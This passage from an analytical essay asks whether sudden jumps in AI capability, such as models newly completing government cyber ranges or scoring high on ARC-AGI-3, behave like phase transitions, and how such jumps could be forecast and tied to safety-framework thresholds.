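The loss on MMLU also formed clusters, including some that were not visible in accuracy among the weak models trained on the 5% mixture. But the distribution of loss on the training text across 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so it did not show the split.

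This split is weak evidence about the models' knowledge, because all the copies started with the same pretrained parameters in their other layers. The scores in the lower cluster also reflect, at least partly, a failure to answer in the required format.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting parameters. The models' average score on MMLU depended on the answer format. They averaged 25.9%, barely above chance, when they had to choose a letter from A to D, but 37.5% when they were scored by comparing the probabilities they gave to the text of each option.

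They also trained one model with 13 billion parameters. Its score on the letter version jumped after about 800 billion tokens, and the jump also appeared under a continuous metric. Answering with a letter is a real skill that a model can acquire suddenly, but such a jump doesn't show that the model suddenly learned history or law.

### Evidence from larger models and later experiments

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with hundreds of large models trained from scratch. The small Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied fit the same pattern. All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned the copying task, while some runs of smaller models never did.

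Benchmark averages for these models vary much less. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained most of the 50 runs, and their paper *PolyPythias* (2025) reports only two outliers, both 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had spiked. But runs with similar averages often chose different answers. Agreement between runs of the same size was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A stable average can therefore hide differences in which questions each model gets right.

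Repeated training runs of models with more than a billion parameters have given similar results, but there are few of them. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, three 3-billion-parameter runs averaged 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5% on a set of benchmarks. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train 7- and 32-billion-parameter models to write code. Across three runs per setting, the success rate had a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less.

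Neither study was designed to find skills that a model either has or lacks, and three runs can easily miss a split. If a fifth of all runs fail, three runs will all succeed 51% of the time. Madaan and colleagues' ten models also had similar scores on the letter version of MMLU, but only because none had learned it.

Training runs of smaller models have split in other reinforcement learning experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), some runs learned several classes of equation while others got stuck on the easiest class. One version of the method got past the easiest class in six of eight runs.

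Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, worked out what decides the result of a run. Their models played puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, occasionally stopped working for good, and the models had to learn to switch to another. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine obstacle-tool pairs, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some.

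The models made a group of attempts at each puzzle. They could learn the switch only from a group in which at least one attempt switched and won. Before training, the researchers calculated D, the number of such groups that a run could expect. The curve they fitted to 400 runs can be written as

P(run learns to switch) ≈ 1 − exp(−(D/45)^1.5).

This probability is 10% at about 10 groups, 50% at about 35 and 90% at about 80. If one lucky group were enough, the exponent would be 1 and the number of groups would grow by a factor of 22 between 10% and 90%, as it does for the chance of at least one head among many coins. Here it grows by a factor of about 8, which suggests that early successes make later ones more likely.

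When the researchers continued training 30 runs that had failed to learn the switch, 21 learned it. The split therefore depends partly on when training stops, as it does in Pythia.

### How far the parallel with k-SAT goes

At a given clause density, each random formula is either satisfiable or not, and the satisfiability probability is the share of formulas that are satisfiable. Similarly, at a given model size, each training run either learns the skill or doesn't, and the success probability is the share of runs that learn it. A success probability of 50% therefore means that half the runs learn the skill, not that a typical model has half the skill.

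Training runs differ from random formulas in several ways. Researchers can add clauses to one formula until one of them removes its last solution, but they can't follow one model across sizes because each size needs a new run. Adding clauses can never restore a lost solution, whereas making a model larger can lower its chance of success, as it did in the counting experiment. A formula is either satisfiable or not, but researchers must decide what score counts as success for a run, such as 20% or 50%. This choice matters little if few runs score between those two values.

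The most important difference is that the transition window in k-SAT narrows as formulas get larger, but nobody has shown that the window for learning a skill narrows as language models grow.

The experiments by Zhao and colleagues can't settle this because they use model size as the control parameter. A proper test would also vary a separate system size, such as the length of the sums, and would need many runs. With ten runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for 200 runs.

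Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied model size separately from their control parameter, D, testing models with 1.3, 10.7 and 85 million parameters, along with ten other changes to the training method. Curves with a shared slope fitted all 13 settings about as well as curves with separate slopes (p = 0.46). So they found no sign that the window narrows with model size, although with 70 runs per setting they could easily have missed a slow change.

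Two studies measured how the width of a transition changes with size in other settings. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, in 350 grokking runs, the window in training time narrowed as a power of the modulus, which served as the system size in place of the number of neurons. In *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, Seidler and Abel (2025) added noise to pictures and found that the width of the fall in image classifiers' accuracy follows a power law in model size. The first result concerns when networks learn and the second concerns how much noise a trained network tolerates, so neither study measured the share of runs that ever succeed.

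Montanari and Wang (2026) provide a closer match to k-SAT in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. They trained a single-neuron network to find a hidden direction in d-dimensional data. A run succeeded if the correlation between the neuron's direction and the hidden one was at least 1/2. The control parameter, the number of training examples divided by d, corresponds to clause density. They calculated a threshold of about 6.0 examples per dimension for large d. The success rates over 60 runs per setting, with d between 1,000 and 4,000, agreed well with this figure.

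The neuron has d trainable weights, so in this case the model does grow with the system size. But Montanari and Wang proved only that, above the threshold, a path towards the hidden direction appears early in training. Simulations support their hypothesis that training then follows this path. For a skill such as adding long numbers, nobody has identified a ratio that corresponds to clause density.

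## Were the benchmark jumps of 2026 transitions, and could they be foreseen?

The most striking benchmark jumps of 2026 came from commercial models finished a few months apart. Nobody outside the companies that build them can train such a model 200 times with different seeds, so the evidence is usually about ten test runs per model. Some of the best-documented results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI places a model in a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and records how far it gets in attacking the network without human help.

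### The 32-step network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026 on The Last Ones, a cyber range with a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not finish in any of its 10 attempts.

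The success rate therefore rose from 0% to 30%, while the average number of completed steps rose from 16 to 22. The chain model gives a way to compare these two changes. Suppose every step has the same probability f of ending the run. The average number of completed steps is then

(1 − f)(1 − (1 − f)³²)/f,

and the chance of completing all of them is (1 − f)³². Solving the first formula for f gives these figures:

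| model | average steps | implied risk per step | implied completion rate | completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 4.7% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 2.4% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Halving the risk per step is enough to double the completion rate, so the jump from no completions to three needs no special explanation. But the chain fits the results only moderately well. A model with a 22% completion rate would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time, and a model with a 46% rate would finish three or fewer of ten runs about 25% of the time. Over all 20 runs, the chain predicts about seven completions, and there would be three or fewer only about 5% of the time.

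This is probably because some of the later steps are much harder. Both models seem to have got through the early steps fairly reliably and then stalled. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in total, 96 of them in its three finished runs, so its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, close to Opus 4.6's average of 16. If the risk of failure were the same at every step, unfinished runs would have averaged about 13 steps for Mythos Preview and 12 for Opus 4.6.

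In that case, the completion rate depends mostly on a few hard steps. The average number of steps is not fully independent of that rate, because most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 comes from the same three completions that produced the jump in the success rate. If those three runs had stalled where the others did, Mythos Preview would have averaged about 18 steps.

A run could also end because the model used up its budget of 100 million tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so part of the failure risk in the chain model comes from the token limit.

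Results also changed between versions of one model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. That difference is weak evidence of improvement, because two models with the same true success rate would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the later checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

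### A network with no planted route

The Last Ones contains a weak route that its designers planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, says in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

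A dozen runs can't precisely establish either rate in this apparent change from 0% to 100%. If Sol also had 12 attempts, the true rates could be as close together as 22% and 78% by the usual 95% standard, applied to each model separately. A model with a true success rate of 22% has a 5% chance of failing all 12 attempts, and a model with a rate of 78% has the same chance of succeeding on all 12.

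In a chain of steps, the total risk across the steps is the negative logarithm of the success rate. It falls from 1.51 at a success rate of 22% to 0.25 at 78%. The number of steps cancels out, so a roughly sixfold fall in the risk per step would be enough to explain the jump. A threefold fall would be enough if Sol had only 5 attempts, while 20 attempts would require an eightfold fall.

Sixfold is a low estimate of the minimum fall, because it assumes both that Sol was unlucky and that Astra was lucky. If the true rates were exactly 22% and 78%, we would expect to see both results in only one of 400 such experiments. If we require the two results together to have at least a 5% chance, the smallest possible fall is about fifteenfold.

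Tests of single skills give some idea of whether a fall that large is plausible. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, compares the same two generations. The average success rate rose from 94% for Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra on simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws. The measured failure rates therefore fell from 6% and 15% to zero. A fifteenfold fall would have left failure rates of 0.4% and 1%, low enough that a test of moderate size could easily record no failures.

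However, Sol evaded detection 51% of the time and Astra 52%. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching the network, so evasion probably mattered less there than it would in a well-defended company. If an attack required three separate evasions at those rates, Sol could succeed at most 13% of the time and Astra at most 14%, so there might be almost no jump between the two models.

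### More than one way in

A chain may be the wrong model for a network without a planted route. The Last Ones has 32 known steps, but in Zero Energy a model has to find its own way in, and several ways might work. Suppose the model tries ten routes, each with the same independent chance of success, and needs only one to work. Overall success rates of 22% and 78% then correspond to 2.5% and 14% for each route, and the risk per step has to fall by a factor of only 1.9. Even the fifteenfold fall shrinks to a factor of about 2.8. Trying several routes makes the curve steeper, as repeated attempts at a benchmark question do.

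These factors can be compared with the pace of earlier progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. If the risk of failure is constant per minute of task, doubling that length means halving the risk. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, four months after Sol came out in July. The February trend would reduce the risk by a factor of about 1.8 in that time. At the same rate, a sixfold fall would take about a year and a fifteenfold fall about a year and a half.

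The models improved much faster than the February trend if there was essentially one way in, but at close to that rate if there were about ten. We can't determine which from the success rates alone. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already done better than the trend predicted, and in spring AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend. The two models solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure their limits.

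The time allowed for a run may also have sharpened the jump. Constantin gives a median solving time of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at median costs of $429 and $168. Both models have a 100% success rate, but the newer one is nearly three times as fast. If Sol were slower than GPT-6 Astra by the same factor, it would need about 118 hours. With a hypothetical limit of 80 hours and little variation between runs, Sol would nearly always fail and GPT-6 Astra would nearly always succeed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI thinks Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

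### Original research as a marker

AISI also reports a change in how the models worked. Both Astra models treated the network as an open problem, formed and tested hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute called this original and experimental security research and had not seen it in its ranges before. This report is the most interesting evidence for a change in kind because it describes what the models did rather than whether they succeeded. Zweig and colleagues asked for this kind of independent marker in k-SAT.

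This result is still hard to interpret because the test changed along with the models. Earlier ranges had a planted route, so a model could win by applying known techniques and had little reason to do research. Comparing Astra's runs with Sol's failed runs on the same network would help. If Sol also formed and tested hypotheses but chose worse ones, Astra is better at something both can do. If Sol only worked through known techniques and then gave up, the case for a change in kind is much stronger.

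Some evidence suggests that Sol could do original research. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol discovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. Finding a new flaw in one program is a narrower task than working out an attack on a whole network, so this doesn't prove that Sol approached Zero Energy as Astra did. But these discoveries make it unlikely that original security research first appeared with Astra.

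AISI also misconfigured the range, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold in the network. If Sol had the same advantage, the mistake can't explain why Astra succeeded and Sol didn't. But it makes Astra's success weaker evidence that it could carry out an attack from outside, since the models may have skipped the hardest part. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

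The evidence from Zero Energy supports the claim that the models became much more capable, but it doesn't show a phase transition. It includes no series of models that differ only in scale, no second quantity that corresponds to system size, and only one comparison between neighbouring generations. A fast but steady fall in errors, combined with several ways to succeed and a limited budget, could produce the same result.

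### A partial score on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people could solve all the environments at launch, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

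The same model got both November scores, which are 30 points apart. Its lower score, on the standard setup, was at least partly due to how the test connected the model to the game. The low scores in March may also have been partly due to the setup, so it would be wrong to attribute the entire rise of about 70 points to a new ability in the models.

A model could also score 70.3% in more than one way, because the scoring takes into account how many actions a player needs compared with people. It might get full credit on about 70% of the material and none on the rest, which would suggest that it lacks some skill the remaining levels require. Or it might finish every level but use more actions than people do, losing about 30% of the credit throughout. Scores for each level, from several runs each, would distinguish the two cases.

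A model that finishes a level by trying every possibility needs far more actions than a person who has understood the rules. OpenAI reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and beat its human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels. This result is hard to explain as lucky trial and error and is good evidence that the model infers rules from a few observations, though it doesn't show whether that ability arrived suddenly.

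The rise was fast. If every level were an equally hard chain of steps, the risk of failure per step would have to fall 13-fold for the score to go from 1% to 70.3%. Levels of mixed difficulty would normally make the average rise more slowly. One explanation for the fast rise is that all the levels depend on the same skill of discovering unknown rules, so a model without it fails nearly everywhere. But the two scores are eight months apart, so the shape of the curve between them is unknown, as it was for GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

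### Why loss is a poor guide to accuracy

The usual way to predict such a rise is to train small models, fit a curve to their results, and extend the curve to a larger model. This works well for loss. Accuracy is harder to predict, even on multiple-choice tests, which involve no chains of steps. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues explained one reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024).

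The probability a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next, tends to rise predictably with scale, but its grade on the question can still drop if the probability of a wrong option rises more. Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options on each question, and these change much less regularly with scale.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. It adds that a well-chosen metric removes some of the irregularity but not all of it.

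In their own experiments, Lourie and colleagues found that even the loss can be hard to forecast. Their small models were very sensitive to settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they could not make out a law for the loss. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A forecast can therefore fail because the small models were badly tuned, and even with good tuning, small errors compound when the curve is extended.

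One early way to get a signal from models that score at chance was to train them a little on the task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues found that success rates then began to rise at smaller model sizes, and that more training examples moved this point lower still. They modelled how the shift depended on the number of examples and extrapolated to zero to estimate when a model without the extra training would start to improve. In the best cases, this worked for models with up to four times the computation of those they had tested. That is a small range, since in a chain with a = 1/3, four times the computation raises the success rate only from 10% to 23%.

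### Forecasting with hints

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make a benchmark gradually easier until even small models get some answers right. One method shows the model the beginning of a correct solution. Another shows the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden. A third lets a stronger model influence the choice of every token.

For each model, accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, H. More help also had much the same effect as more scale, so a single formula could describe both. Leaving aside the upper and lower limits on accuracy, it is

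accuracy = 1/(1 + e^−(bC + cH + d)),

where C is the logarithm (base 10) of the training computation and b, c and d are fitted constants. The ratio c/b says how much computation a hint is worth. If b were 1 and c were 6, for instance, revealing half the solution (H = 0.5) would help as much as 1,000 times the computation. Small models with hints therefore supply the data that is missing at H = 0, and the researchers then use the formula to predict how a large model will do without hints.

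They tested this on Delphi, a family of models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters. Without hints, models scored near zero on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K up to 10²² operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9·10¹⁸ operations upwards scored more than 7%. Using only models with up to 10²⁰ operations, and help from a stronger model, the formula predicted the 25.9% score of a model with 1,000 times as much computation to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

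This is strong evidence that a flat success rate can hide progress that other measurements detect and that is useful for prediction. But the main comparison leaves out families in which every model scored zero without hints, because predicting zero is trivial. Those families are important to a safety team because they would show how often the method predicts a rise that doesn't come.

The assumption that hints and scale are interchangeable could also fail. If the hard part of a task is having the first idea, a hint supplies exactly what the small model lacks, so its success with the hint is weak evidence of when a larger model will have the idea unaided. The method also requires a correct solution or a stronger model. Zero Energy had no planted route, so its designers had no ready-made solution to reveal in parts, though human experts could have tried to produce one.

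### Reading solutions and learning from past runs

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give the model being tested a solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model. At each token they record measures such as where the expert's choice ranks among the model's predictions and how uncertain those predictions are. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the right next step highly when given the steps before it.

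They combined 80 such measures to rank 18 models on reasoning benchmarks that they had not used to choose the combination. The average rank correlation with the models' true performance was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. Ranking the models by their loss on general web text gave 0.36. But we can't tell from a good ranking when a model's score will rise above zero. In a separate experiment closer to that question, the researchers extrapolated from the results of early checkpoints to a point with 18 times as much training computation, with about half the error of existing methods.

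Instead of using a fixed formula, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs. The network takes a new run's accuracy so far, together with the probabilities that the model being trained gives to about 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the accuracy later in the run. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve that converts average loss into accuracy. Its uncertainty ranges were also about right, containing 77.6% of the true scores when they should have contained 80%.

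These errors are small partly because there was little variation to predict. On MMLU, predicting the average score from the training data gives an error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. A low average error over such tasks doesn't show that the method can predict a rise from 1% to 70%. The method also needs the first 20% of the run it is forecasting, so a company can't use it to decide whether to start training a model, though it could help the company decide whether to pause a run already under way.

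None of these experiments forecast performance on anything like Zero Energy, where a run lasts many hours and the model has to find its own way in. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest long agent tasks as a future use of hints. AISI could begin with The Last Ones by starting a model at step 8, 16 or 24 and measuring how often it finishes. If the risk of failure were a constant 4.7% per step, a model would finish 22% of the time from the beginning and 68% with eight steps left. A much lower rate from step 24 would mean that some of the last steps were unusually hard.

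### Safety rules triggered by a test score

Some AI companies have rules that take effect when a model reaches a certain capability. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the highest level for cybersecurity is Critical. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

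This is an existence measure, since it depends on whether the model can do something at all. A test score measures this imperfectly. Suppose a rule takes effect if a model solves a range at least once in 12 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% will fail all 12 attempts 54% of the time, and the rule will not apply. An attacker who can make 59 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per attempt, that would cost about $10,000.

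A score of zero is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. For example, if Sol failed on Zero Energy 12 times, its true success rate there could still be as high as about 22%. OpenAI avoided the mistake of treating a score of zero as proof of safety when it assessed Astra. After preliminary tests, it said it could not rule out the Critical level, which puts the burden of proof on showing that the capability is absent. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company delayed Astra's release after those tests.

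In this case a test triggered the rule before release, so nobody had to forecast the jump. But by then the model existed, and its developer already had to protect it from theft and misuse. A company that wants to prepare before training needs a measure that rises before the success rate does. The number of completed steps was such a measure on The Last Ones, where Opus 4.6 completed half the steps of the attack on average but never finished it. Success with hints could be another. An earlier trigger causes more false alarms, because a model may improve on the easy steps and never get past the hard ones.

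The rule must also specify how much effort testers should make. AISI's results improved with more tokens, up to the largest budget it used, and with a later checkpoint of the same model. According to Thesis9, AISI describes the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling". A model that stays below a threshold in one test may cross it with ten times the budget, or a month later after further training. Retesting later versions at a budget an attacker could afford therefore matters more here than measuring one version's success rate precisely.

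The tests on Zero Energy had OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. That is appropriate for measuring capability, but the results overstate what an ordinary user can do with the public version. In November OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical but still released them, with tighter safeguards. Thesis9 reports that only approved security users can get the more permissive version.

The wording of the rule would be open to interpretation even if the success rate were measured perfectly. AISI said that its result supports the Critical rating because the models had devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be correct if the targets had different defences. Whether a model is rated Critical then depends on which defences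 a target must have to count as hardened, which a company can define before it runs the test.
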